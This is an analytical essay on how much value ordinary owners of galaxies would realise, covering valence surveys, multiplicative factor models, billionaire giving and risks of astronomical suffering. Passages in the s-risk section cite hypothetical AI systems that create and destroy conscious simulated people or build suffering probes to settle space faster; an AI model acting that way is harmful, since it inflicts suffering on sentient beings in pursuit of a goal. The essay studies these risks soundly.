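They also cite a survey from *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2023), where valence means how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. Gómez-Emilsson had already argued in *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain* (2019) that ordinary rating scales compress a long tail into a few points, much as a logarithmic scale does.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy ran the survey in 2019 on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid $1.75 per response. They received 110 responses and removed 13 that looked like bots or jokes, which left 97 adults aged 21 to 64. Respondents named their three most pleasurable and three most painful experiences and rated them from 0 to 10 on a slider. They then wrote down how many times more intense the top experience was than the second.

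The median answer was a ratio of 2 for both pleasure and pain. After the researchers dropped ambiguous and inconsistent answers, 77 remained for each question, and at least three-quarters of those were 1.5 or higher.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reason that if each step doubles intensity, about six steps would separate the mildest experiences from ones a hundred times as intense. (Six doublings make 64, and seven make 128.) But further down a list of experiences ranked by intensity, neighbouring experiences normally differ by less, so covering the same range may take many more steps.

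Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also simulated people who remember 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences. At almost every point, simulated experiences with a lognormal distribution matched the survey answers better than ones with a bell curve. This supports a fat tail only if respondents use numbers in roughly the same way. If a minority exaggerated, the reported ratios would have a long tail even if everyone's feelings had the same modest range. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy acknowledge this problem and propose testing for hyperbole in a larger survey.

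When comparing two experiences, 88 per cent of respondents on pleasure and 86 per cent on pain stated a larger ratio than their own ratings implied. Ratings of 10 and 8, for example, imply a ratio of 1.25. The researchers infer that people compress a wide range of intensities into the top of the scale. Alternatively, people may be bad at putting numbers on feelings, in which case neither the ratings nor the stated ratios are strong evidence about the tail.

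Even a true hundredfold range would not imply that *v* is 0.01, because the range runs from a person's mildest feeling to their strongest, while *v* compares an average use of resources with the best one. Peak experiences are also short, and nobody knows whether a mind could sustain them.

The evidence is even weaker for minds unlike ours, which might fill most of the galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that Russell and Dostoevsky had remarkably similar brains, and wonder how much more a larger or more interconnected mind could feel. This is a good reason to be unsure where the ceiling is, but it isn't evidence that the ceiling is high. More intense feeling also need not mean a more efficient use of resources, since a mind that feels a thousand times as much may take a thousand times the resources to run. And if engineers learn to build ecstatic minds using few resources, ordinary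 owners can have them too. A high ceiling lowers *v* only to the extent that these owners don't want what lies near it, or don't know that it is there.

### Value as a product of factors

The multiplicative model, in which a future's value is the product of independent factors, gives another reason to expect a low *v*. If diversity is one of the factors, a future of happy, free clones does badly. In one example from MacAskill's series, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.021.

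If five independent factors are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, each has a mean of 1/2. Because they are independent, the mean of their product is the product of their means, which is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 0.03.

The percentiles take a little more work. The negative logarithm of each factor follows an exponential distribution, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which has a known distribution. Writing *L* for −ln *x*, the chance that the product of *N* factors is at most *x* comes out as

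*x* × (1 + *L* + *L*²/2! + … + *L*^(*N*−1)/(*N*−1)!).

With five factors and *x* = 0.034, *L* is 3.38 and the bracket is 22.0, so the chance is 0.75. This makes 0.034 the 75th percentile. At *x* = 0.48 the chance is 0.999.

| Number of factors | Mean | Median | 75th percentile | 99.9th percentile | 99.99th percentile | Mean as a fraction of the 99.99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
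| 5 | 0.031 | 0.009 | 0.034 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.00006 | 0.0004 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.009 |

Moorhouse and MacAskill define the best feasible future as the 99.99th percentile, but use the 99.9th in their example. The last column uses the 99.99th, and it is the one to compare with *v*. On this model, *v* is about a quarter with two factors, a twentieth with five and a hundredth with ten.

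### How much the model's assumptions matter

Nobody has measured these factors, and fairly modest changes to the assumptions move *v* across much of its range.

| Assumption about the five factors | Average value | As a fraction of the best feasible future |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and multiplied | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Two always score 1, the rest multiplied | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| All five scores equal, multiplied | 0.17 | 0.17 |
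| The worst score on a factor only halves the total | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Independent and averaged | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The scores are probably correlated, because a society that reflects carefully and governs itself well would tend to get several things right together. If all five scores are always equal, the value of the future is the fifth power of a single score and averages 1/6. The chance of a mostly-great future rises from 0.6 per cent to 13 per cent. Negative correlation lowers the average value. If a score of *u* on one factor means a score of 1 − *u* on another, their product averages 1/6, compared with 1/4 when they are independent.

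In the basic model, a zero on any factor makes the total value zero, which is much harsher than the way people judge lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves compare a flawed future to a person who has everything but suffers from chronic pain or severe depression. They think such a person's wellbeing might be closer to that of the median life than to that of the best lives. That is a heavy loss, but the median life is still worth a good deal. If the worst score on a factor only halves the total, each of the five factors ranges from 0.5 to 1, and the average value is (3/4)⁵, or about 0.24.

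If each factor contributes separately, we should average the scores, which gives an average value of 0.5. The best feasible future scores only 0.92, because even the luckiest one in 10,000 futures rarely score perfectly on every factor, so *v* is about 0.55. About 62 per cent of futures would be mostly-great, and even a linear view would be easygoing.

Whether to multiply or average the factors is a moral question. It depends, for example, on whether happiness is still valuable without autonomy, or knowledge without anyone to enjoy it. Facts about wealth or citations can't settle this, and the right method may differ between pairs of factors.

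**Wealth.** Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that growing richer may fix some flaws even if no one aims at the best future. If abundance reliably brought two of the five factors up to 1, *v* would rise from 0.05 to 0.14. But they argue that slavery and the subjugation of women came from prevailing moral beliefs rather than a shortage of resources. Industrial farming, which makes tens of billions of animals miserable every year, has grown alongside wealth.

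Wealth helps least with flaws that nobody notices. In two of their examples, a liberal society bans the most valuable goods, the way most countries now ban most recreational drugs, or uses its resources early when using them more slowly would have achieved more. Its citizens could be perfectly content with either mistake.

The number of factors depends partly on how we divide them. Happiness could be one factor, or two if we score intensity and duration separately. If each factor is independent and equally likely to get any score from 0 to 1, counting happiness as two factors instead of one halves the estimated average value of the future, although nothing about the future has changed. It is safer to choose the factors first, estimate how well likely owners would do on each, and then multiply. Five independent factors with means of 0.9 give an average value of 0.59, nearly twenty times the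 result for means of 0.5.

### Being unsure whether the tail is fat

Moorhouse and MacAskill also offer an argument for people who doubt that the tail is fat. They argue that even someone who is only unsure whether it is fat should have an expected distribution with a fat tail. They cite the economist Martin Weitzman's work on catastrophic climate change as an example of the same pattern.

To see why, measure value in units of an ordinary use. Suppose that the chance of a use exceeding *x* units is 2^(−*x*) if the tail is thin and 1/*x* if it is fat, for *x* above 1. Someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is fat should put the overall chance at

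0.9 × 2^(−*x*) + 0.1 × 1/*x*.

At *x* = 100, the thin-tailed part is less than 10⁻³⁰ and the fat-tailed part is 0.001. Doubt makes the fat tail ten times smaller but does not change its shape. A use that is better than all but one in 10,000 is worth about 1,000 units, compared with 13 if there were only a thin tail.

The probability of a fat tail still matters. If it is 0.1 per cent, the one-in-10,000 use is worth only about 15 units. The expected distribution still has a fat tail, but the tail begins to make a difference only among uses so rare that even a best feasible future might not contain them. A finite amount of matter may also hold only a finite amount of value, which would cut the tail off at some point.

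Uncertainty about the tail does not necessarily make the expected *v* tiny, and concluding that it does is a worse mistake. Suppose the best use is equally likely to be 2 or 1,000 times as good as an ordinary one. Then *v* is either 0.5 or 0.001, and its expected value is about 0.25. If we set an ordinary use at 1 unit, the best use has an expected value of 501 units, but dividing 1 by 501 gives about 0.002, which is not the expected *v*.

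These answers differ by a factor of more than a hundred because the calculations hold different values fixed. The one that gives 0.25 assumes the best use is equally valuable on both hypotheses and lets the value of the ordinary use vary, while the one that gives 0.002 fixes the ordinary use and lets the best use vary. 0.25 is the right figure for estimating what fraction of the possible value other owners will achieve. 0.002 suits someone who thinks a fat tail would make the best use better than expected and wants to know how much effort to put into reaching it.

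### When a single value is missing

Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile can be read as an extreme case of the multiplicative model, in which one factor falls to zero and makes the total value zero. His essay *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important qualities. Losing any one of them, he writes, would lose most of the expected value of the future. He adds that if aliens had evolved just these three, we might want to be their friends. This suggests that beings could differ from us in many other ways with much less loss of value.

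His example of a mind that replays one perfected experience forever depends on how an efficient agent searches. The agent tries various experiences, stops when further searching would use more resources than the likely improvement is worth, and then repeats the best one it found. People, however, often prefer something new even when the old thing was better.

One reply is that nearly every agent needs to explore, so something like boredom would arise without anyone planning it. But such exploration is only a means to an end, and it stops once the agent finds a good enough option. Rivals or a changing environment could prolong it, though an owner with secure control of a galaxy may face neither.

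A better reply is that the argument depends on very strong optimisation. Agents with slightly different goals often do much the same things if they don't push those goals to the limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that the main theories of wellbeing have similar implications today for how to help people. Money, health and education promote wellbeing whether it consists in good experiences, satisfied preferences, or a list of goods that includes knowledge and friendship. The theories' implications diverge once a civilisation can design minds from scratch, because it can then supply bliss without friendship, or satisfied preferences with little joy. So ordinary owners' restraint gives some protection against fragility, though advanced technology weakens that protection.

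Small errors may also be harder to make than the examples suggest. Yudkowsky imagines someone listing human values and leaving one out, but people and machines can learn things from examples that nobody could write down. No one can fully describe what makes a face look right, yet image models trained on photographs produce convincing faces. But a convincing face only has to look right to us, while values learned this way could match our judgements in every familiar case and still fail when applied to a galaxy of unfamiliar minds.

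The boredom example also fits badly with linear views, because on those views the best future is a single arrangement repeated over and over. Anyone appalled by the endlessly repeated moment must either give up linearity or hold that the thing worth repeating is large enough to contain variety, such as the whole history of a world. On that version of the linear view, the best use of a galaxy is to fill it with copies of the best such history, and filling it with copies of that history's best moment instead may lose almost all of the value.

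## What good people's default uses of space would do

A decent person who owned a galaxy would probably use it much as people use money now. They would look after themselves and their family, honour what they hold sacred and give something to strangers, without asking which use of the galaxy is best. Estimating *v* for such owners means working out which uses they would choose, what each is worth, and how much they would set aside for others.

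### Eight uses and five ways to judge them

The table compares eight uses of space with leaving it empty. The first three columns cover the main theories of wellbeing, on which it depends only on pleasure and suffering (hedonism), on satisfied preferences, or on an objective list of goods such as knowledge, friendship and freedom.

The last two columns concern how to add up welfare across lives, where welfare means pleasure minus suffering. The total view sums everyone's welfare. A critical-level view does the same but subtracts a fixed amount for each new life, so creating a life improves the world only if that life is clearly better than barely worth living.

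| Use | Hedonism | Preference satisfaction | Objective list | Total view | Critical-level view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal consumption | + | + | + | + | + |
| Very long lives | + | + | + | + | + |
| Copies of the owner | + | + | + or − | + | + or − |
| Monuments and status displays | 0 | + or − | 0 or + | 0 | 0 |
| Societies of the owner's culture | + | + | + or − | + | + or − |
| Religious projects | + or − | + | + or − | + or − | + or − |
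| Nature preserves | + or − | + or − | + or − | + or − | mostly − |
| Idle galaxies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sign changes most between the last two columns. Suppose the critical level is 50 units of lifetime welfare, and an owner creates 100 people who each live 100 years and enjoy 40 units over their lifetime. The total view gives +4,000 and the critical-level view gives −1,000, so on the critical-level view the owner should have left the place empty. One new person who lives 10,000 years at the same yearly welfare also enjoys 4,000 units, but the critical-level view subtracts 50 only once, which leaves +3,950. Some versions instead subtract an amount per year of life, which removes this difference. Most wild animals live short lives with little welfare, so nature preserves tend to do badly on the critical-level view even if the animals are happy on balance.

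Other signs depend on details that an owner might never consider:

- **Status.** If two owners each want more galactic art than the other, satisfying one frustrates the other.
- **Religion.** Worship may be joyful or grim. If the faith is false, its followers get what they want but live in error, which counts against their lives on any list that includes knowledge.
- **Culture.** A society can be happy and satisfied while keeping some of its members in subjection, which is bad on a list that includes freedom.
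- **Nature.** On hedonism, the sign depends on whether wild animals suffer more than they enjoy.

A positive use of space can also have almost no value. A galaxy has about 5 × 10¹¹ stars, and a common-sense utopia around each would hold 5 × 10²² people in total. If an owner kept the galaxy for personal consumption and had a thousand times the welfare of any of those people, they would achieve at most 2 × 10⁻²⁰ of the best value on a linear view. By contrast, the welfare of copies and societies grows with the resources spent on them. An estimate of *v* for ordinary owners therefore depends mostly on how many galaxies they would fill with minds and how well those minds would live.

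### The monument and its builders

A monument may be worthless while the minds that design and repair it have lives that matter. Let *p* be the value-efficiency of the finished product, *q* that of the minds that make it, and *w* the fraction of resources that runs those minds, averaged over time. Then

*v* = (1 − *w*) × *p* + *w* × *q*.

Suppose the monument scores 0 and its builders use 2 per cent of the galaxy. If the builders have *q* = 0.05, *v* is 0.001, all of it from them. If they are miserable, at *q* = −0.05, *v* is −0.001. But if the product is itself a happy society with *p* = 0.05, the builders raise or lower *v* by only about 2 per cent.

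The producers matter more than the product when the product is nearly worthless and the work never ends. If builders spend 1,000 years on a statue that stands for 10 billion years, *w* is at most 10⁻⁷. Research, live performance and simulated worlds, however, need minds for as long as they last. Settling space probably needs few minds, because most of a probe's mass is fuel, propulsion and shielding.

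Forethought warns that self-interested owners might create lives of little value, or even bad ones, such as those of digital servants, if the owners benefit. Engineers might also design servants that never complain and sincerely enjoy serving. Under hedonism, creating such servants adds value, but under an objective list theory, their servitude could outweigh their pleasure.

### Do selfish wants run out?

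A common reason for optimism is that people can use only so much for themselves. Someone a billion times richer doesn't want a billion times as many dinners, so the surplus might go to altruism. MacAskill represents this with a *quasilinear* utility function, in which the benefit of selfish spending flattens out while the benefit of altruistic spending keeps growing.

For example, suppose an owner's utility is 100 × ln(*c*) + 0.001 × *g*, where *c* is spending on themselves and *g* is giving. Each unit given away adds 0.001, while another unit of selfish spending adds 100/*c*, which falls to 0.001 when *c* reaches 100,000. The owner therefore gives away everything above 100,000 units. An owner with 1,000 units gives nothing away, but one with a billion gives away 99.99 per cent, even though their altruism is very weak.

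The usual reply is that some selfish wants are linear too. Forethought's examples include wanting 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, wanting ever more blissful copies of oneself, and wanting more shrines to one's own image. MacAskill's summary of the essay, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, adds the wish to collect galaxies "like stamps". If our owner also values each unit spent on copies at 0.0011, the whole surplus goes to copies rather than giving. When both wants are linear, even a slight preference for one can determine how the owner uses almost the entire galaxy.

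The saturation argument predicts which wants will determine how the surplus is used, but it doesn't imply that those wants are kind. The reply shows only that linear selfish wants are possible. Few people today seem to want a trillion copies of themselves, though nobody has yet had that option. If nine owners in ten have selfish wants that run out, most resources could go to some form of altruism. Forethought expects the altruistic share to grow but doubts that it will become a majority, and points out that ideological aims can also be linear and mistaken.

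Linear selfishness could turn out well. Forethought considers a view on which goodness is a property of experiences and people perceive it directly, so those who have the best experiences tend to recognise them as such. If total welfare is also all that matters, owners who want endless bliss for themselves could come close to the best future without aiming at it. Forethought sees some merit in both assumptions but advises against confidence in either. The best experiences might also be too alien for owners to have while remaining themselves, just as a bat could not learn what being human is like and still be a bat. Owners would then have no selfish reason to create them.

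### What billionaires do with their money

Billionaires offer a partial test, since their wealth far exceeds what most people could spend on themselves. Forethought puts their total wealth at about $16 trillion. At an assumed real return of 5 per cent, that would yield $800 billion a year without reducing the principal. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that return.

In a footnote, MacAskill extrapolates the giving figure from an estimate that people with more than $30 million gave $190 billion in 2022. Billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth, so they gave about $47.5 billion if their giving was proportional to their wealth. As a check, he notes that the 50 biggest US donors, some of whom are not billionaires, gave around $16 billion in 2024, and that a third of billionaires live in the US.

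Newer figures leave the result roughly where it was. *Billionaire Census 2026* (Imberg and Shaban, 2026) counts 3,795 billionaires with $15.1 trillion at the end of 2025. City AM's *Forbes 40th Annual World's Billionaires List* gives a 2026 total of $20.1 trillion. The Independent's *Top 50 US philanthropists donated $22.4 billion in 2025* (2026) reports that giving by the top 50 US donors also rose. The last row below assumes that all billionaires increased their giving by the same 40 per cent.

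| Wealth estimate | Income at 5% | Giving | Giving as a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, $16 trillion | $800 billion | $50 billion | 6% |
| Imberg and Shaban, $15.1 trillion | $755 billion | $50 billion | 7% |
| City AM, $20.1 trillion | $1,005 billion | $50 billion | 5% |
| City AM, with 40% more giving | $1,005 billion | $70 billion | 7% |

Recent gains have been much larger than 5 per cent. Imberg and Shaban report that billionaire wealth grew by $1.7 trillion in 2025, partly because there were more billionaires, and $50 billion is only 3 per cent of that growth.

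The choice of denominator matters more than the choice of wealth estimate. Most of this income is reinvested, and MacAskill guesses that giving makes up 20 to 50 per cent of what billionaires spend. Imberg and Shaban find that only 15 per cent of billionaires own a private jet, although the median fortune is about $2 billion. This suggests that demand for ordinary luxuries does saturate, as the optimists expect, but that billionaires mostly use the surplus to buy more assets.

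Yearly giving may understate how much of a fortune ends up with charity, because some of it goes to charity when the owner dies. Gioino (2026), in *There are fewer than 4,000 billionaires worldwide*, reports that billionaires will pass $6.6 trillion to spouses and children over the next decade, but the census itself states only that family will inherit "a sizeable share" of that sum. Charities will receive some of the rest. Charitable bequests in the US, mainly from the wealthiest estates, grew by 16.6 per cent in 2025 to $62 billion (Fortune, 2026).

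Individuals differ widely in how much they give during their lifetimes. According to Forbes figures reproduced by Graphic Online, the 400 richest Americans have given away 4.6 per cent of their wealth, down from 5 per cent a year earlier, and 40 per cent of them have given less than 1 per cent. ProPakistani's *Many US Wealthiest Billionaires Are Also World's Least Charitable to the Public* (2026) puts the figure at 0.06 per cent for Elon Musk and 31.87 per cent for Warren Buffett. These percentages fall when stock prices rise faster than people give. InvestmentNews' *Wealthy donors stay the course on giving* describes new AI billionaires, including Anthropic's founders, who say they will give away much of their fortunes, but so far these are mostly promises.

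This evidence counts against the idea that wealth by itself makes people generous. It is weaker evidence about owners of galaxies, who will have far more money and will be able to buy things that nobody sells today. Giving money away also doesn't mean using it well. If owners gave away 6 per cent of their resources and the recipients achieved a tenth of the best value with them, giving would contribute 0.006 to *v*.

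### Cheap happiness or more consumption

Competition need not force *v* towards zero. Settlers who care only about expansion would outrun those who stop to create happy lives, but settlers who want happy lives can spread as fast as possible, claim the last galaxies within reach, and only then start building. Their probes need to carry only some extra instructions, which weigh almost nothing, and error-correcting codes can keep these intact. If this slowed them by one part in a billion, they would fall 10 light-years behind over a journey of 10 billion light-years, which is tiny compared with the width of a galaxy. And because only so many galaxies are within reach, expansion ends before such a small handicap can become decisive.

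Suppose such settlers take half of the galaxies and pure expansionists, who create nothing of value, take the rest. If their happy societies achieve a tenth of the best value, average *v* is 0.05, and if they come close to the best, it is nearly 0.5. For the argument to hold, owners must be able to defend what they claim without using most of it up, and somebody must want to create the happy lives, though the wish need not be strong. An owner who used 1 per cent of a galaxy for near-best lives would bring *v* to about 0.01, provided nothing terrible happened in the other 99 per cent.

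The pessimistic argument starts from what people want now. AI systems that reliably do what people ask would in effect make everyone much richer, and people spend most of their wealth on themselves, their families and their friends. A typical American household devoted about 3 per cent of its spending to gifts and charity in 2019, and centuries of growth have not clearly raised the share of income that people give away. Most people still eat meat although many of them dislike what it does to animals, which suggests that people tend not to act altruistically when it requires a noticeable sacrifice.

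If that 3 per cent achieved a tenth of the best value and consumption added almost nothing, *v* would be about 0.003. *v* could be negative if making what people consume involved much suffering, for instance if AI systems worked better when they could suffer. This estimate is weak because it extrapolates from households that still have rent to pay, while the saturation argument concerns what people do after they have bought everything they want for themselves.

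These two arguments are compatible, since one concerns what owners would have the resources to do and the other what they would choose to do. On a linear view, a range of about 0.003 to 0.05 seems reasonable for ordinary owners before subtracting any suffering. MacAskill's best guess for the expected value of the whole future, if humanity survives, is 5 to 10 per cent of the best, but his estimate includes what people who aim at the good achieve by themselves and through trade.

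### Goods that owners want as means

Owners with almost any goal will want some things that may also be good in themselves. Forethought lists knowledge, the spread of life and complex systems, feats of engineering, and satisfied preferences. If any of these is good in itself, then even a galaxy devoted to shrines would contain some good.

People who want something only as a means usually stop acquiring it sooner than people who want it for its own sake. In Forethought's example, Alice wants to own as many books as possible, so she never stops buying them. Bob wants books because being well read is useful to him, so he stops when another book would no longer help. He would also give up books altogether if he found a cheaper way to learn. Similarly, an owner who needs forests only for their products may replace them with factories. The most valuable goods might not be useful for anything else,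 in which case nobody would have an instrumental reason to produce them.

Owners who valued knowledge for its own sake would use some of every galaxy's resources to study questions with no practical use. Owners who wanted knowledge only for its practical uses could devote far less to research, because one discovery can serve every galaxy that receives a copy of it. If the research needed to run a galaxy took a millionth of one galaxy's resources, and the results were copied to all 20 billion galaxies, research would use only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ of the total.

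## Whether ordinary uses would contain large amounts of suffering

The range of 0.003 to 0.05 for ordinary owners leaves out suffering. Owners with no wish to hurt anyone may still produce suffering while they pursue something else, just as people who want knowledge only as a means will still produce some of it. If they produce enough suffering, *v* falls below zero, which means it would be better for their galaxies to be empty.

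Researchers call the possibility of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding everything Earth has seen so far, a *suffering risk* or *s-risk*. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, divides s-risks by their cause:

- *Agential* risks come from agents who want to cause harm, whether out of sadism, hatred or a desire for revenge.
- *Natural* risks involve no powerful agent, as when animals starve on a planet that nobody has visited.
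- *Incidental* risks arise when an efficient way of reaching some goal causes suffering as a by-product. The agents responsible either don't care or would prefer a painless method but won't pay the extra cost.

Ordinary owners would mostly cause incidental suffering. Natural suffering doesn't result from anyone's use of a galaxy, and deliberate threats matter mainly for bargaining.

### What each route needs

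Digital workers are the possible source of large-scale suffering with the clearest economic motive. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad 2025) covers both emulations, which copy the causal structure of a brain on a computer, and advanced successors of today's AI systems. Both would cost far more to develop than to run, so a developer could profit by running a great many copies as cheap labour. If the copies have welfare, these workers could make up most of a civilisation's population.

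Whether the workers suffer depends partly on what makes them productive. Bostrom has warned that anxious or unhappy minds might work best, and imagined a worker on a steep treadmill whose next break will come when it dies, in 49 years. Hanson expects emulations to spend most of their time working but to be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, reply that his forecast depends on economic pressures happening to promote wellbeing.

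Sotala and Gloor also suggest why a designer might give workers pain but no joy. They draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions prompt specific responses, as when fear makes an animal flee. Positive emotions, on this theory, encourage open-ended activity such as play, which builds skills and friendships over time. A superintelligence that wanted its subordinates to carry out fixed duties might find negative emotions useful and positive ones a waste. So might any owner who wanted obedient workers and had no interest in their development.

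Designers may be able to do without pain, however. In the standard mathematical model of learning from rewards, a learner maximises the sum of its future rewards, with a reward *t* steps away multiplied by γ^*t*, where γ is slightly less than 1. If the task never ends, adding 1 to every reward raises the value of every strategy by the same amount, 1/(1 − γ), so the best strategy stays the same. Rewards that run from −1 to 0 can therefore be shifted to run from 0 to 1 without changing what the learner should do. This gives no reason to think that learning requires punishment, although one version may be harder to learn from in practice, and nobody knows whether the sign of a reward is related to how a system feels.

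Workers might also suffer while developers are still building them. Bradley and Saad give the illustrative, hypothetical case of Emma, an emulation based on scans of thousands of brains. She goes through the equivalent of several million years of disordered processing, then about another million before she can think coherently, and her developers confine her, watch her and alter her goals. If development involved 5 million years of distress and a billion copies then worked for ten years each, the copies would live through 10 billion years of experience, and development would add only 0.05 per cent to that. Mistreatment during development could be a grave wrong, but it would affect *v* much less than whether the finished workers suffer.

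Simulations and experiments cause suffering if they are detailed enough for their inhabitants to feel and if less detailed ones would not answer the question being studied. Sotala and Gloor describe an AI system that creates conscious simulated people, studies their psychology in various situations, and then destroys them. A simulation of evolution could repeat all the animal suffering in Earth's history. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, adds that rivals might simulate countless possible battles in fine detail to plan for war.

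Research simulations need not take up much of the universe, because owners can copy the results from one galaxy to another. But predictions of what a neighbour will do next are useful only locally and soon go out of date. An owner with many rivals might therefore devote a steady share of resources to simulating them, while an owner with secure borders would have little reason to.

Entertainment could involve large numbers of sentient characters. Baumann cites gladiator fights and public executions as evidence that many people enjoy violence, and notes that today's violent games are victimless only because their characters are fictional. A player may kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents. If each player meets a thousand sentient characters an hour while playing, and each character runs for a minute, about 17 exist at any moment per player. But a program may be able to portray suffering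 without feeling it, as an actor can. The victims would have to be sentient only if convincing behaviour required real feeling, or if players insisted on real victims, in which case the suffering would be deliberate rather than incidental.

Farmed and wild animals would live beyond Earth only if settlers took them along. Some people want to spread life for its own sake, and Tomasik quotes a 1994 book in which Marshall Savage calls it a crime to refuse. Baumann classifies the suffering that settlers would spread this way as incidental. A one-in-a-million chance of stocking a million planets with as many wild animals as Earth has would add, in expectation, one more Earth's worth of them.

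Settlers could give every reachable star a planet full of animals and barely change *v*, though. Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so the animals would live on about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the starlight. Even if their suffering were as bad, per unit of energy, as the best use is good, it would lower *v* by only 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Biological animals could therefore determine the sign of *v* only for owners who did almost nothing else of value, such as those who kept whole galaxies as nature preserves.

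Simulated animals have no such limit, because computers could use nearly all of a star's energy. Tomasik thinks people might simulate nature for its beauty, for science or as pets. He also expects digital intelligence within a few hundred years, while terraforming a planet takes thousands, so computers may spread through space long before forests do.

### Factory farming as evidence

Factory farming is the best-known case of large-scale incidental suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* presents it as a precedent for what future growth might do, since the Industrial Revolution greatly accelerated economic growth and led to the suffering of billions of animals. Sotala and Gloor cite a United Nations estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012, nearly ten per person alive at the time. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering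 caused by animal farming may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the last few centuries. Farming on Earth is not an s-risk by Baumann's definition, which requires suffering several orders of magnitude greater than today's.

These animals are miserable because people wanted cheap meat, eggs and milk, and crowding was the cheapest way to supply them, not because anyone set out to make them suffer. A farmer who gives hens more room has to charge more, and most shoppers buy the cheaper eggs. The price doesn't account for the hens' misery because hens cannot bargain.

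This precedent is strong evidence that people who dislike cruelty can still cause a lot of it. A forecaster in 1921 who expected moral progress to keep human-caused suffering from growing would have been badly wrong. The precedent is weaker evidence about what owners would do if they could design their workers and food from scratch, because farmers started with animals that could already feel pain, and for most of history the only way to get meat was to raise an animal.

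Ben West, whose argument Sotala and Gloor report, concludes that people are "not evil, just lazy". People created factory farms because they wanted efficiency, and the same desire could lead them to end factory farming if growing meat from cell cultures became cheaper than raising animals. He makes a similar point about forced labour, which became less attractive as machines improved.

The argument is strongest when the substitute is cheaper, just as good and available to everyone. If substitutes took 99 per cent of the market at the 2012 level of demand, people would still kill 680 million animals a year for food. Some buyers might want meat from animals because they value its authenticity, or because their ancestors ate it. Moorhouse and MacAskill's view that slavery came from prevailing beliefs rather than a shortage of resources also suggests that a cheap alternative might not be enough.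 Both explanations could be partly right, since machines can weaken the economic interest in a practice while beliefs keep it going.

Even if cheap substitutes ended factory farming, they would not protect other kinds of minds. Substitutes make one product without suffering, but a new industry can create new victims before anyone develops a painless method for it. Better ships made possible the transatlantic slave trade, which had close to 12 million African victims. How far the precedent applies to space therefore depends on how often the first cheap method that owners find will cause suffering, and how quickly they will replace it.

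### Whether owners would choose the painless method

Ordinary uses would contain incidental suffering only if it were useful to someone, and it seldom is. For example, an owner who wants a palace gains nothing from its builders' misery. As technology improves, owners will have more methods to choose from, so a painless method is more likely to need about as few resources as the most efficient one.

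Even weak concern for suffering would prevent most of it if painless methods needed few extra resources. Suppose owners with no concern for suffering would use a painful method for 20 per cent of tasks, because it uses the fewest resources for those tasks. Suppose also that in nine out of ten of those cases, a painless method uses at most 1 per cent more. Owners willing to use 1 per cent more resources to avoid causing suffering would then use painful methods for only 2 per cent of tasks.

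The optimistic case also relies on an asymmetry in what people want. Many people would give something up to prevent suffering, while very few would do so to create it. Some writers use the name *will argument* for the inference that the future will be good because people will want it to be. Sotala and Gloor accept that outcomes optimised for what people value are more likely than outcomes optimised for the opposite.

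But unless there are common laws or the parties can make a deal, a compassionate majority can prevent suffering only in the regions it owns. On a linear view, *v* is an average over everyone's resources, so indifferent owners still lower it in proportion to what they own.

Baumann's definition of indifference also covers people who would prefer a painless method but won't make sacrifices for it, which describes many people who eat meat. Tomasik notes that many brilliant people know what farm animals go through and eat them anyway, so greater intelligence or knowledge may not change behaviour. An agent that cares about suffering might also accept it in order to settle space sooner. Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in settling space loses the equivalent of 10¹⁴ potential lives, so spending a year designing painless probes would lose about 3 × 10²¹. Sotala and Gloor suggest that a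 utilitarian superintelligence that took such figures literally might build probes that suffer.

Owners cannot try to avoid causing suffering that they don't recognise. A United States National Research Council committee argued that, on the existing evidence, we should consider at least all vertebrates capable of feeling pain. A program that sorts data inside a large AI system has no nerves or face, and its owner might never wonder whether it feels anything. Tomasik and others call such programs *suffering subroutines* if they do feel pain. Sotala and Gloor argue that the simpler an algorithm can be while still suffering, the more suffering algorithms an indifferent builder would create by accident. If suffering requires a specific kind of self-model, there may be few or no suffering subroutines.

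Self-interest can also bias people's judgements about which minds matter. People have an incentive to discount the interests of AI systems they already use. Bradley and Saad start with brain emulations because useful ones are still far off, so nobody yet has an incentive to discount theirs. They cite a 2024 survey in which younger people were more concerned about the suffering of language models and thought sentient AI systems more likely within a century. This could mean that concern will grow as younger generations replace older ones, or just that people become less concerned as they age.

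Mistakes may be hard to reverse once settlement has begun. Probes that carry a design for workers that suffer could copy it into every galaxy they reach, and the error-correcting codes that preserve an owner's good intentions would also preserve this flaw. One reply is that it is better to keep the option open, because people can stop later if they discover a problem. Tomasik doubts that they would stop. He expects that if people found a vast new source of computing power, most would use it to run more minds, some of which might suffer terribly.

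Sotala and Gloor add a more general reason for pessimism. Many things must go right for a life to go well, and one failure can spoil it, so changes that nobody steers will tend to make lives worse. They cite research by Roy Baumeister and colleagues finding that bad events affect people more strongly than good ones. But they also cite a study in which slum-dwellers reported more satisfaction with their lives than outsiders would expect. All of this concerns human psychology, which designers of digital minds need not copy.

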